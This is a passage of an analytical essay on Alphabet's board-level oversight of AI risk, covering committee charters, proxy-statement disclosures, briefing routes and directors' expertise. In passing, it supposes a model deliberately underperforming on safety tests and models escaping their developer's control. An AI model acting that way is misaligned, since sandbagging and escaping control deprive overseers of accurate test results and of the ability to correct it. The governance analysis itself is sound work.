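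But the change matters for AI because the committee's charter covers the principal risks "facing Alphabet and its businesses", and "civil and human rights" was the entry on the old list that most clearly concerned harm to other people. Under the new wording, the biased face-recognition product would reach the committee if it seemed likely to lead to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. If the people it misidentified never found out why the police had stopped them, the risk to Alphabet might look small even though the harm to them would be just as great.

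In its summary reply to a 2026 shareholder proposal on AI oversight, the board states that the full board's responsibility for risk includes the human rights risks of AI. That statement carries less weight than the old charter wording, because a charter sets a committee's continuing duties, while a reply to a proposal describes the board's position that year, which the board can change the next year without amending anything.

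### When the full board oversees a risk itself

The Risk Committee's charter exempts the committee from overseeing any risk for which the full board or another committee provides "direct oversight". This is a sensible way to avoid duplicated work, but it also means that the Risk Committee's job depends on what the full board does.

In its summary reply on AI oversight, the board says the full board is "ultimately responsible" for risk, including "the strategic, execution, and human rights risks associated with AI". It says its committees provide focused oversight of legal, policy, operational and reputational risks. Those are the Risk Committee's four categories, so the reply gives that committee a supporting role.

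Readers can only infer how the clause and the reply fit together. One possibility is that the full board oversees AI risk directly, so the Risk Committee is not responsible for it. In that case, no committee would have a duty to review AI periodically. The full board could discuss AI as often as it liked, but Alphabet's governance guidelines set no schedule for these discussions.

This reading is probably too strict. The full board's list of risks, in the guidelines and the proxy statement, includes "significant litigation and regulatory exposures". If everything on that list counted as direct oversight, the clause would exclude Google's largest antitrust cases from the Risk Committee's oversight, even though those cases are the reason the committee exists. The phrase "ultimately responsible" is also weak support for this reading, because the proxy statement applies it to the board's role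 in risk generally, including risks delegated to committees.

More likely, the full board and the Risk Committee share oversight of AI. The board would oversee strategic, execution and human rights risks, and the committee would oversee legal, policy, operational and reputational risks. Most AI problems would then fall to one or the other, but no committee would be responsible for AI as a whole. If criminals used Gemini to break into hospitals' computers, the incident could fall to both, and the documents do not specify which would lead.

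Full-board oversight gives all ten directors the same information and includes Sundar Pichai and the two founders, who know the technology well. A full board that reviewed AI regularly would also be in a much better legal position than Blue Bell's board was. But Pichai and the founders are also the people whose decisions most need checking. The Risk Committee has only independent directors, so moving a subject from the committee to the full board brings three insiders into the discussion.

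Data privacy raises the same difficulty. The 2026 proxy statement lists "data privacy, including cybersecurity" under the full board, but the governance guidelines, which the board had revised three months earlier, do not include it in the full board's list. In its summary reply to a shareholder proposal on privacy, the board says that "our Board and its committees" oversee the legal, regulatory and reputational risks of handling data. Legal and reputational risks belong to the Risk Committee, so the reply implies that this committee is involved without naming it. The board and the committee may well share the work sensibly, but if the board oversees privacy directly, the Risk Committee's charter relieves the committee of responsibility for it.

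### The same three directors

The Audit Committee and the Risk Committee have the same three members and the same chair, so the exact boundary between them matters less than it otherwise would. If one committee leaves an AI problem to the other, it still goes to the same three people. But a problem could be overlooked if those three leave it to the full board while the other seven directors assume the Risk Committee is handling it.

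The overlap in membership also weakens the case for having split the old committee. Scott+Scott argued that legal and regulatory risk had been "competing for attention with financial controls and accounting functions". A separate charter and separate meetings protect some time for legal and regulatory risk. But the same part-time directors now have to prepare for both sets of meetings, so they still have to divide their attention between the two subjects.

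The settlement did not specify who should serve on the new committee, which Epstein supported partly because Alphabet had independent directors available for it. Four independent directors sat on neither committee, so the board had other options. It may have preferred the three who already knew the compliance work, a reasonable choice for a committee's first year.

### Sorting five AI risks by the text

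The table assigns five AI risks using only the charters and the proxy statement's division of duties.

| AI risk | Closest wording | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that never earn back their cost | Audit: financial matters, capacity. Full board: strategic and financial risks | Audit Committee and full board |
| A chatbot that harms a minor | Risk: legal and reputational risks. Full board: significant litigation | Risk Committee, perhaps also the full board |
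| A dangerous capability found in testing | Nothing specific | No clear answer |
| Misuse of personal data | Full board: data privacy. Risk: compliance with the law | Two answers that may conflict |
| Loss of AI staff | Compensation: human capital management. Governance: management succession | Compensation Committee, or two committees for top managers |

Of the risks listed, **data-centre spending** is the easiest to assign and the most direct threat to shareholders' money. Under the text, the full board and the Audit Committee have compatible roles. The board decides whether the strategy is sound, and the committee monitors how Alphabet pays for it and whether the company has too much or too little capacity.

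**Loss of AI staff** falls mainly to the Compensation Committee. Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee Charter* includes human capital management in the committee's purpose, which would cover fifty Gemini researchers leaving for a rival. If a top executive left, the Compensation Committee would share responsibility with the Governance Committee, because the two jointly oversee the risks of management succession. If so many people left that Gemini fell behind, the loss would also become a strategic risk for the full board.

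When **a chatbot harms a minor**, it is much easier to tell which committee is responsible after a lawsuit than before any complaint. Suppose a teenager injures himself after weeks of conversation with a Gemini chatbot. Once his parents sue, the case is a legal and reputational risk and belongs to the Risk Committee. If many families sue, it may also count as significant litigation for the full board. Neither charter mentions the safety of users, and the proxy statement's account of the five committees' duties uses the word "safety" only in connection with the workplace. Before anyone complains, the Risk Committee could still treat early signs of harm as a legal or reputational risk, but managers would have to recognise them as one and report them.

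**Misuse of personal data**, such as training a model on private emails without permission, used to be the old committee's responsibility because its list included data privacy and security. The proxy statement now points to the full board, while the Risk Committee oversees compliance with the law, including privacy law. The clause on direct oversight could remove the committee's share of responsibility. A director on the Risk Committee and a director outside it could each believe in good faith that the other was dealing with the problem.

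**A dangerous capability found in testing** is the hardest risk to assign to a committee. Suppose Google DeepMind's tests show that an unreleased model can give attackers substantial help in breaking into computer networks. Nobody has been hurt, Alphabet has broken no law, and the public doesn't know. The discovery might be an operational risk, but the charter doesn't define that term. It might be an execution risk related to "product innovation", which would put it before the full board. It would become a legal risk if the company were about to breach SB 53 by breaking its own published safety framework. A director could defend any of these readings, and a manager wouldn't have to tell the board under any of them.

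The directors may have settled the matter in private, since they can add a topic to the Risk Committee's work without changing its charter or announcing the addition. If they have not settled it, the board will hear about the capability only if a manager decides it is serious enough to pass on.

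## Reading what the proxy statements say about AI briefings

Managers largely decide what Alphabet's directors learn about a dangerous model, so it matters how often managers brief the board on AI and what they tell it. Alphabet describes these briefings each spring in three parts of its proxy statement, which are the letter from the board's chair, the pages on risk oversight and the board's replies to shareholder proposals. The chair's letters have become less specific about the briefings since 2024.

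### How the wording changed

Alphabet's 2024 *Schedule 14A*, the filing that contains its proxy statement, opens with a letter from John Hennessy, the board's chair. Hennessy wrote that "regular reports and updates from the Audit and Compliance Committee" and from senior managers had kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI strategy and emerging issues such as users' safety, privacy and human rights. He also named the AI Principles that Google published in 2018 as a standard for judging the company's work.

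A separate paragraph on responsible AI described the topic as "regularly and extensively covered" at full board meetings. Directors received regular reports from senior managers who worked every day on applying the AI Principles, and the committee received its own reports. In its reply to a shareholder proposal, the board said the committee's reports covered new AI technology, its use in Alphabet's products, the related business plans and "other AI-related matters". A reader in 2024 could therefore see that information reached the board both directly from managers and through the committee.

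Hennessy's next letter, in Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025), did not mention the AI Principles or any reports to the board. He wrote that directors continued to "work actively with management" to ensure robust governance of AI, and he listed controls, safety policies and risk assessments without explaining who told the board about them.

Alphabet also removed the paragraph on responsible AI from the opening pages. It probably did not single out AI, because it cut the neighbouring paragraphs on the environment, human rights, privacy and lobbying at the same time and sent readers to a website instead. It added a general sentence about the board regularly reviewing risks that its committees had escalated, which could cover AI but does not mention it.

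In the latest letter, from 2026, Hennessy described the board as "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development, again without mentioning reports. Alphabet repeated its claim about frequency in the board's reply to a shareholder proposal on AI oversight, describing AI strategy as a "long-standing topic" that the full board discusses "regularly and extensively" when it meets.

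The wording is nearly the same as in 2024, but the topic has changed from AI to AI strategy. A discussion of strategy could cover only whether Gemini is catching up with its rivals, and not whether it is dangerous. The change may be accidental, since the heading above the sentence refers to "AI strategy and risk".

The change at committee level looks more significant. In 2024 the Audit and Compliance Committee "regularly" received reports on AI. In 2026 the Risk Committee helps oversee risks related to AI "as needed". That phrase could be flexible wording for a committee only six months old. But someone has to decide when there is a need, and a manager will usually know about a problem before a director does.

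More reassuringly, the 2026 proxy statement also lists "regular updates" from management on legal, regulatory and operational risks among the Risk Committee's responsibilities. This is firmer wording than the charter's "as necessary or appropriate", and the updates could well include AI.

In 2024 and 2025, the biography of Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, described him as co-chair of Google's AI Responsibility Council, a management body. The 2026 version mentions only the Trust & Compliance Council, though it adds responsible AI development to his teams' work. It does not state whether Google closed the AI council, merged it with another body or gave it a new chair.

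### What meeting counts can show

Each proxy statement gives the number of meetings in the previous calendar year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Audit Committee (Audit and Compliance Committee until October 2025) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk Committee | Did not exist | Did not exist | 1 |
| Compensation Committee | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Governance Committee | 4 | 4 | 4 |
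| Executive Committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The meeting counts are most useful for ruling things out. The Executive Committee (Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai) did not meet in any of the three years, so it cannot have held formal discussions of AI. The Risk Committee existed for only about ten weeks of 2025 and cannot have discussed AI at more than one meeting that year. In its reply to a 2026 proposal on privacy, the board says this committee "meets regularly" with key managers. The committee may have met again by April 2026, but at the end of 2025 regular meetings were still only planned.

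Page attended all of the board's regular meetings in 2024 but missed two special meetings, which took his attendance below 75%. A company must name any director who falls below that level.

Meeting counts reveal little about what directors discussed. The full board met eight times in 2025, two more than the year before. AI could be the reason, but so could either of two court decisions that year: a ruling that Google's advertising tools for publishers had unfairly excluded rivals, and a final judgment in the antitrust case over its search business. The Audit Committee's thirteen meetings are just as hard to interpret, because for most of the year the committee was still responsible for legal and compliance risks as well as the accounts.

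Directors can also make decisions without meeting if they all agree to a resolution in writing. The Compensation Committee did this eighteen times in 2025 and the Audit Committee eight times. Directors may also talk to managers informally between meetings. The number of meetings doesn't show whether a board that met eight times spent five minutes or a full day on the safety of Gemini.

### A scale for grading disclosures

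A simple scale helps to separate informative statements from reassuring ones. The examples below are invented.

- **Structure:** the statement names who is responsible. "The Risk Committee oversees AI risk."
- **Activity:** it reports that something happened. "Managers briefed the Risk Committee on AI four times this year."
- **Content:** it describes what directors heard or saw. "In March, the committee saw the results of tests on whether a new model could help attackers break into computer networks."
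- **Result:** it reports what changed. "The committee asked for stronger safeguards, and the company delayed the release by three weeks."

Each level is easier to check than the one before it. An outsider can hardly disprove that a committee "oversees" a risk, but a former employee could contradict a claim that the committee saw particular test results. Specific claims also carry more legal risk, since a proxy statement must not be materially misleading. Words such as "robust" and "rigorous" don't raise a statement's level, because they don't describe an event.

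The grade applies only to what the company discloses about its oversight. A board could supervise AI very well and publish nothing about it except the name of a committee.

| Year and place | Statement in brief | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chair's letter | The committee and managers gave the board regular reports on AI | Activity |
| 2024, opening pages | Full board meetings regularly and extensively covered AI | Activity |
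| 2024, reply on AI oversight | The committee heard about new AI technology, products and business plans | Content, but only topics |
| 2025, chair's letter | The board works actively with management on AI governance | Structure |
| 2025, opening pages | The board regularly reviews risks that committees escalate | Activity, but not specific to AI |
| 2026, chair's letter | The board is actively engaged in overseeing responsible AI | Structure |
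| 2026, chair's letter | The new Risk Committee strengthens oversight as generative AI spreads | Structure |
| 2026, reply on AI oversight | Full board meetings regularly and extensively cover AI strategy | Activity |
| 2026, reply on AI oversight | The Risk Committee helps oversee AI risks as needed | Structure |
| 2026, reply on AI oversight | Committees report back to the full board | Activity, but not specific to AI |

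Some of these grades are debatable. "Actively engaged" doesn't identify a report, a meeting or a decision, so a reader learns only that the board considers AI part of its job, though the phrase could be read as describing an activity. The 2024 list of topics barely earns the highest grade in the table, because it gives the subjects of the reports but none of their contents.

No statement reaches the level of a result. The passages in the table also leave out:

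- how many times managers briefed the board or a committee on AI, and for how long;
- who gave the briefings, and whether anyone from Google DeepMind's safety teams took part;
- whether directors saw the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, or reports of incidents;
- whether an outside expert checked what managers told them;
- what the board asked managers to change, delay or stop.

The 2026 reply on AI oversight identifies the people who give the briefings only as "key management personnel". The board's reply on privacy names the chief legal officer and the chief compliance officer as people the Risk Committee meets when appropriate, but neither officer builds or tests Gemini.

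### AI risk in the annual report

In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet describes the dangers of AI in much more detail than the board's part in managing them. Companies must list the main risks to their business in a section called "risk factors". Alphabet's risk factor on AI covers harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, copyright infringement, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. The protection of minors may be a recent addition, because the shareholders behind the 2026 proposal on AI oversight quoted what appears to be an earlier version of the list that omits it.

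The company also admits that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise. It warns that unintended uses of its AI could harm human rights, privacy or employment. Elsewhere in the report, it says that a downturn could leave it with computing capacity it cannot easily repurpose, that AI features may have unforeseen security weaknesses, and that competitors are trying to hire away its staff.

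The risk factor on AI does not mention models that give expert help with weapons or escape their developer's control, though both are among the hazards that the new California and New York laws address. The closest entries are "cybersecurity" and unintended consequences. The omission may be reasonable, since risk factors cover what could hurt the company and its investors. They also protect the company from later complaints that it hid a danger, which encourages lawyers to write long lists of things that "may" happen. A risk factor is good evidence that the company has recognised a risk, but very weak evidence that its directors have discussed it.

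The Risk Committee provides one link between the list and the board. According to the 2026 proxy statement, its responsibilities include reviewing what the annual report and proxy statement disclose about the risks it oversees. If the committee does this, its three members should read at least part of the company's account of AI risk once a year.

### How cybersecurity reaches the board

The same annual report shows that Alphabet can describe a route to the board in some detail. For cybersecurity, the route has five steps:

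1. Incident teams log privacy and security incidents at Alphabet and its suppliers.
2. A working group from several departments regularly reviews the significant ones and decides whether to escalate them.
3. Any incident that could be material, meaning important enough to matter to investors, goes promptly to designated senior managers, and senior management makes the final decision on whether it is.
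4. Senior managers regularly discuss cybersecurity risks with the Risk Committee and tell it about any material incidents.
5. The committee reports its findings to the full board as appropriate.

Alphabet also identifies the head of the specialist teams, a vice president with more than twenty years' experience. Its internal auditors have their own cybersecurity team, which tests the company's defences independently. According to the report, cybersecurity threats had not materially affected the business.

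On the scale, this account covers structure, activity and some content. It does not give the number of briefings, and the one result it reports is about the state of the business, not anything the directors did. But a reader can see where a warning might be stopped. For example, if senior managers wrongly decided that an incident was not material, the Risk Committee might never hear about it.

Alphabet discloses more about cybersecurity than about AI mainly because the law requires it. Since 2023, the SEC has made listed companies describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risks and how the responsible committee learns about them. It has no equivalent rule for AI, so the difference in disclosure isn't evidence that Alphabet's directors take cybersecurity more seriously. Alphabet may have an equally clear process for briefing directors on AI that it has chosen not to describe, or it may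 have none.

Some AI problems would go through the cybersecurity process anyway. If thieves broke into Google's systems and stole the code for Gemini, the incident teams would log a security breach and the five steps would follow. But if Google DeepMind's own tests showed that Gemini could help attackers break into hospitals, there would be no breach to log. That finding would have no published route to the board, even though it could be more worrying for the public than the theft.

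The 2026 proxy statement lists cybersecurity under the full board, while the annual report gives the Risk Committee responsibility for it. Alphabet evidently lets the committee oversee a subject even when it is on the full board's list. This supports the view that the board and the committee share oversight of AI, although the Risk Committee's charter could be read more strictly.

### What court cases can add

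Board minutes would be much better evidence than a proxy statement, because directors approve them as a record, not as an argument for how shareholders should vote. Shareholders who inspect minutes before suing usually have to promise confidentiality, but the public may learn what the minutes contain if a lawyer describes them in open court or a judge quotes them.

This happened in the derivative suit that led to the Risk Committee, when the pension funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, described the board's minutes to the judge. He complained that directors noted some warnings but changed nothing, which on the scale is activity without a result. If he was right, Alphabet could truthfully have reported that the board received regular updates on the subject, and shareholders would not have known that the updates changed nothing.

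This was one side's account in a competition case, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Still, it shows why shareholders should not take too much reassurance from a claim that the board "regularly" covers a topic.

### The case for saying little

Alphabet has some good reasons not to publish everything its directors hear about AI. The usual ones are legal privilege, trade secrets and the need for candour, and each is a stronger reason to withhold some kinds of information than others.

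**Legal privilege** protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients about legal advice. Publishing the advice can end that protection and let opponents use it in court. This concern is real at Alphabet because Walker is both its chief legal officer and the executive whose teams handle responsible AI development, so some AI briefings probably contain legal advice. But privilege generally doesn't cover the fact that a meeting took place, so Alphabet could disclose the number of briefings and the job titles of the people who gave them without revealing the advice.

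**Protecting trade secrets** is a stronger reason for silence about unreleased models. If Alphabet announced that directors had seen alarming test results for an unreleased model, competitors would learn about its plans and attackers might learn what to look for. This reason is weaker after the release, because Google already publishes model cards, which are short technical summaries, and reports that include test results. Adding that the board saw those results before the release would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

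People speak more candidly in private. An engineer may hesitate to tell directors that a safety test went badly if the remark could appear in a public document, and directors may avoid asking naive but useful questions. This is a convincing argument against publishing minutes, but a much less convincing one against publishing totals, such as the number of AI briefings. Alphabet already discloses how often its board and committees meet, and nobody seriously suggests that this stops directors from speaking freely.

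A more practical objection is that "AI briefing" is hard to define. Google uses AI in its search, advertising and cloud businesses, so a discussion of almost any product could count as one. Alphabet could report many briefings even if none of them covered safety. A company that expected outsiders to judge it by the number of briefings might also split one long briefing into four short ones.

This objection is sound, but Alphabet could address it by counting something narrower. It could report how many times managers showed the Risk Committee the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether they did so before each major Gemini release. That would not reveal legal advice, unreleased products or anyone's private opinion. However, it would be easy to make a mistake in such a specific statement, so a company's lawyers may prefer "regularly".

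## Judging the directors' expertise

A frank and detailed briefing is useful only if the directors can understand and challenge it. Alphabet's board claims "unmatched expertise in technology and risk management" in its 2026 reply to the shareholder proposal on AI oversight, and argues that this expertise makes changes to its committee charters unnecessary.

The board supports the claim by listing occupations, such as technologist, scientist and investor, and singles out the two founders and the chief executive for praise. It doesn't compare itself with any other board or connect any director's experience to a particular AI risk.

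### Four kinds of expertise

"Technology" covers several subjects, and a director can be an expert in one and know little about another. For example, if managers reported that a new Gemini model might help attackers break into hospital networks, directors with different expertise would ask different questions.

- **Computing in general** covers chips, software and networks. A director who knows it might ask how quickly hospitals could repair the weaknesses the model finds.
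- **Machine learning** is the branch of AI in which a program learns from data, as Gemini does. A director who knows it might ask whether further training would make the model better at these attacks.
- **The safety of advanced AI** is the study of how powerful models could cause serious harm and how to test and restrain them. A director who knows it might ask whether the tests would catch a model that performed badly on purpose.
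- **The management of large risks** is a skill that people learn in banks, insurers and other organisations where one failure can be ruinous. A director who has it might ask who can stop the release, and how bad the damage would be if the tests were wrong.

The research firm MSCI made similar distinctions in 2024, when it assessed 24,035 directors around the world. It separated direct expertise in AI, such as work in machine learning, from related expertise, such as an advanced degree in mathematics, and from expertise in AI risks, such as work in data privacy. Only 2.4% of the directors had direct expertise.

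Alphabet's own categories for directors' skills are broader. The 2026 proxy statement lists technology and innovation, finance, global business, nonprofit boards, and leadership. AI comes up only in a reference to the company's "AI-first strategy", and risk management is one item in the description of leadership.

### What each director has studied and done

The table draws on the biographies in the proxy statement and, for R. Martin Chávez, on other sources. It has no column for the safety of advanced AI because none of the ten directors has a documented background in it. Sundar Pichai must deal with the subject regularly as chief executive, but his biography lists no training or specialist work in it.

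| Director | Computing | Machine learning | Large risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Master's in computer science; co-founded Google | None listed | Former chief executive of Alphabet |
| Brin | Master's in computer science; co-founded Google | None listed | Former president of Alphabet |
| Pichai | Led Google's product and engineering work | Directs Alphabet's AI strategy | Chief executive of Alphabet |
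| Hennessy | Doctorate in computer science; Turing Award | None listed | President of Stanford for 16 years |
| Arnold | Doctorate in chemical engineering | Her laboratory uses AI to design enzymes | Former co-chair of the US president's science advisers |
| Chávez | Master's in computer science; former chief information officer of Goldman Sachs | Doctorate on AI in medicine | Former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs |
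| Doerr | Master's in electrical engineering | None listed | Venture investing |
| Ferguson | None listed | None listed | Former vice chair of the Federal Reserve; reinsurance |
| Shriram | Executive at Netscape and Amazon | None listed | Venture investing |
| Washington | Finance posts at software companies; oversaw IT at Gilead | None listed | Finance chief of Gilead, now of Salesforce |

John Hennessy won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on processor design, and he founded the chip company MIPS. Few directors could better judge Alphabet's spending on its own AI chips, but knowing how a processor works isn't enough to predict how a model trained on it will behave.

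Frances Arnold won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and her laboratory now uses AI to help design enzymes. Experiments show whether a designed enzyme works, so she has practice checking confident AI predictions against results. She is also probably the director best able to judge a warning that a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

Chávez has the strongest formal training in AI. His proxy biography gives his doctorate only as "medical information sciences", but NBC New York describes it as focused on AI in medicine. His research used Bayesian belief networks, which use probabilities to link possible causes, such as diseases, to evidence, such as symptoms. Exact calculations become impractical as a network grows. His 1990 paper with Gregory Cooper, *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, presented a method that uses random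 sampling to reach nearly correct answers faster.

Gemini grew out of neural networks, a rival to the approach Chávez studied. In an interview with Haber (2024), in *In the Vault*, he recalled that he and his colleagues "felt sorry for" the people working on neural networks. Computers were too slow for his own approach, and he left for Goldman Sachs in 1993. His doctorate shows that he can follow a technical argument about AI, but it didn't cover how today's models work. He has kept up with the field since then, and his current firm, Sixth Street, uses several AI models to assess investments.

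At Goldman, Chávez helped build SecDB, a database that simulated the bank's trading business. By his account, SecDB showed before the 2008 financial crisis that the bank had a large unprotected position in top-rated debt securities, and the bank then sold or hedged it. When Lehman Brothers failed, Goldman used SecDB to prepare claims against 47 Lehman entities. This experience is useful for a director who must find risks that managers and outside ratings have missed.

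Roger Ferguson has the deepest background in risk. He was vice chair of the Federal Reserve, which tries to stop one bank's failure from harming everyone else, and later an executive at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers against very large losses. He is used to thinking about rare disasters and harm to outsiders. But banks and insurers can study a long history of losses, which doesn't exist for frontier models.

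Robin Washington has spent most of her career in corporate finance, including more than eleven years as chief financial officer of the drug maker Gilead. She knows how a company in a heavily regulated industry controls its spending and reports to investors. Her biography doesn't mention any responsibility for testing whether a product was safe.

As venture investors, John Doerr and Ram Shriram can lose only the money they put in, and one large success can make up for many losses. Releasing dangerous AI models carries nearly the opposite risk, because one disaster might outweigh the benefits of many successful releases. Good judgement about start-ups may therefore be a poor guide to when a company should hold back a model.

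The board's claim is strongest for computing in general. Its record in managing financial risk is also excellent, though nobody could prove it is "unmatched". The board probably has much more expertise in machine learning than most large companies' boards. Only 2.7% of directors at S&P 500 companies had disclosed expertise in AI in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). No public evidence supports the claim for the safety of advanced AI.

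### Where the knowledge sits

The Risk Committee's members (Ferguson, Chávez and Washington) have plenty of experience in finance and risk, but only Chávez has training in AI. Hennessy and Arnold, the two most distinguished scientists among the independent directors, serve on the Governance Committee instead.

Any director may attend Risk Committee meetings, but Alphabet doesn't disclose whether Hennessy and Arnold ever do. As visitors, they would have no vote and less reason to prepare than members. One advantage of their serving on the Governance Committee instead is that it recommends new directors and develops education programmes for existing ones. They could use those powers to bring in the expertise the board lacks.

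The three directors who are not independent are among those closest to AI development. According to a popular story, Google's AI work intensified when Sergey Brin got involved again. Newcomer (2026), in *The Goldman Sachs Exec on AI, Wall Street*, put a version of this to Chávez, who instead credited Pichai's decision ten years earlier to go "all in on AI". Either way, the insiders can't independently check their own decisions. When the independent directors meet without them, Arnold and Chávez are the only ones with documented knowledge of machine learning.

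Where an expert serves on a board may matter as much as having one. ECGI's *Boards and AI* describes a survey of 263 directors in Latin America and the Caribbean, who rated their boards much lower on readiness to oversee technology and AI than on general effectiveness. The paper attributes this gap mainly to how boards are organised. The survey relied on directors' own opinions, and few of their companies are probably similar to Alphabet. Still, Alphabet's board has the same problem in one respect, because much of its scientific talent is outside the Risk Committee.

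### Long service and outside ties

Long-serving directors such as Shriram, Doerr and Hennessy have seen many confident forecasts succeed or fail, so they can compare managers' promises with the results. They may also find it easier than a newcomer would to tell a founder that he is wrong.

But the directors' experience is mostly with an older kind of company. Alphabet announced the appointment of Chávez, the newest of the ten directors, in July 2022 (Alphabet, 2022), four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The board therefore chose all its members before chatbots became Alphabet's most urgent concern. It could have added a specialist in AI safety since then without removing anyone, because its guidelines set no maximum size.

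A director who knows older technology well can also mistake a new danger for an old one. Chávez told Newcomer that "AI is just more software" and compared AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to the trading programs that banks introduced years ago. The comparison is useful, since one trading firm ruined itself in 40 minutes when its software sent real orders by mistake. In the 2024 interview, he concluded that regulators should focus on the points where a program acts on the outside world, because nobody can fully check its reasoning. This approach would help with an agent that moves money, but less with a model that explains to a criminal how to attack a hospital, because the model only produces text.

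He also argued against making developers liable for every harm that involves their models, which he likened to blaming Microsoft for everything people do on Windows. Alphabet would benefit from limiting liability in this way, but he may still be right. In the same interview, he called for some regulation "sooner rather than later".

Outside work gives several directors a view of AI that doesn't depend on Google's managers. Arnold can see how well AI works in a laboratory, and Washington can see how it affects a software company. That work can also give directors a financial interest in AI's rapid growth. The Alumni Society's *R. Martin Chavez*, a 2021 biography, lists Chavez as an adviser or board member at several start-ups, including the AI company Abacus.AI, whose software Sixth Street now uses. Doerr's firm invests alongside Alphabet. A director who profits when AI spreads quickly may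 be slower to ask for a delay, though none of this shows that Chavez or Doerr has put another interest ahead of Alphabet's.

The directors also have many ties to one another through Stanford University. Nine of the ten, all but Ferguson, have a Stanford degree, job or advisory role in their proxy biographies. Hennessy holds a Stanford post named for the Shriram family, and Arnold advises the university's school of sustainability, which carries Doerr's name. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that two Stanford professors had not shown that they were independent enough to investigate directors with close ties to the university. Such connections can make it socially harder to challenge a colleague, though Alphabet's directors may disagree freely in private.

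Alphabet usually pays each independent director $75,000 in cash and $350,000 in stock units a year, and expects each to own at least $1 million of its shares. This financial stake gives them a reason to prevent disasters that would damage the company, but a weaker reason to prevent harm that Alphabet would never have to pay for.

### Borrowing expertise

In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, give several reasons for caution about appointing an AI expert to a board. They warn that other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. They add that suitable candidates are scarce and that many have investments in AI companies. They also think AI is fundamental to so few companies that very few need such a director.

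Alphabet is surely one of those few. The other members of its Risk Committee are also already in danger of deferring to Chávez, the only member with AI training. A second expert might reduce that danger, because the two could disagree in front of their colleagues.

Directors can also rely on expert advisers, and Delaware law protects them if they do so in good faith and the company chose the advisers with reasonable care. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's own officers, so a board can be legally safe even if it gets all its information from the managers it is meant to supervise.

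Outside specialists can provide an independent check. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends them partly because a company's internal auditors may not understand technical risks. A separate ethics board can also advise the directors, preferably through a risk committee. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023) cautions that this works only if directors have some expertise in risk and are willing to act, since advisers usually can't force them to.

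Alphabet doesn't disclose whether its board or committees have hired outside advisers on AI. It does name the two firms that advise the board on pay, Compensia and Semler Brossy, partly because federal rules require it to. Alphabet mentions partnerships with independent evaluators of its models, including the safety laboratory Apollo Research, but doesn't say whether any of them has spoken to a director.

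The disclosures on director training are just as general. Alphabet introduces new directors to its business and strategy, then encourages them to take courses and repays the cost. The proxy statement describes these courses as a way to keep up with corporate governance, without mentioning AI. Directors also complete a yearly questionnaire about the board, its committees and one another. The answers could reveal gaps in their knowledge of AI, but the results are private.

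Most boards seem to learn about AI informally. The Society for Corporate Governance's *AI Governance From Principles to Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 67% of respondents said their boards learned through discussions at regular meetings, 49% through briefings from managers or experts, and 42% through outside advisers. Only 17% of boards have a plan for educating directors about AI, according to figures in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026). Alphabet's silence is therefore ordinary, but most of the companies in these figures only use AI, while Alphabet builds some of the most capable models in the world.

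### Does expertise make a difference?

Companies whose directors know about AI and other new technologies tend to be more profitable. For *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Woerner and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US companies for words related to these technologies. They classed a board as "savvy" if at least three directors qualified, and 26% of boards did. Companies with savvy boards had an average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

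The directors may not have caused the gap of nearly fifteen points. The companies with savvy boards were also worth much more on the stock market, and successful companies may find it easier to attract such directors. The result also depends on which words the researchers count. When they repeated their 2019 analysis with its original list of digital skills, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared.

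The 2019 study found no benefit from having only one or two savvy directors. One board chair recalled that two such directors "talked mostly to each other", but that adding a third made the subject part of every conversation. If something similar applies to AI risk, one trained member on a committee of three may not be enough. However, the study counted savvy directors on whole boards, not committees, and measured only financial results.

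*Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, looked at whether boards use their experts. It covered 14,528 directors at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies from December 2021 to June 2025. An AI model judged each director's expertise from published biographies, and its answers matched those of human analysts 97% of the time in a sample of 254. The share of boards with an AI expert rose from 15% to 25%. But only 14% had an expert who met four further tests: independence, a financial stake in the company, enough time for the job, and a leadership post or a seat on a major committee.

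Alphabet is not among the 19 companies that had at least two such directors in June 2025, although Coca-Cola is. Alphabet's absence may partly reflect how companies write directors' biographies, since its current biography of Chávez doesn't mention AI. The test of influence is also rather easy to pass. Arnold would meet it through her seat on the Governance Committee, even though that committee doesn't oversee the safety of Gemini.

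Directors' wider connections may have a downside. Hudson and Morgan (2024), in *Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity*, found that companies in industries with high exposure to AI tended to have more company-specific risk when their directors also sat on boards in various other fields. Company-specific risk means swings in the share price that the wider market doesn't explain. The effect was weaker at companies with several lines of business, as Alphabet has. But share prices reflect investors' worries, which may have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

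None of these studies measured whether knowledgeable directors prevent accidents. Few companies build frontier models, and catastrophes are rare, so researchers may never have enough cases to test this. Given the profitability result, expert directors could even make a frontier developer less safe. If they raise profits by encouraging faster use of AI, they could also encourage riskier releases.

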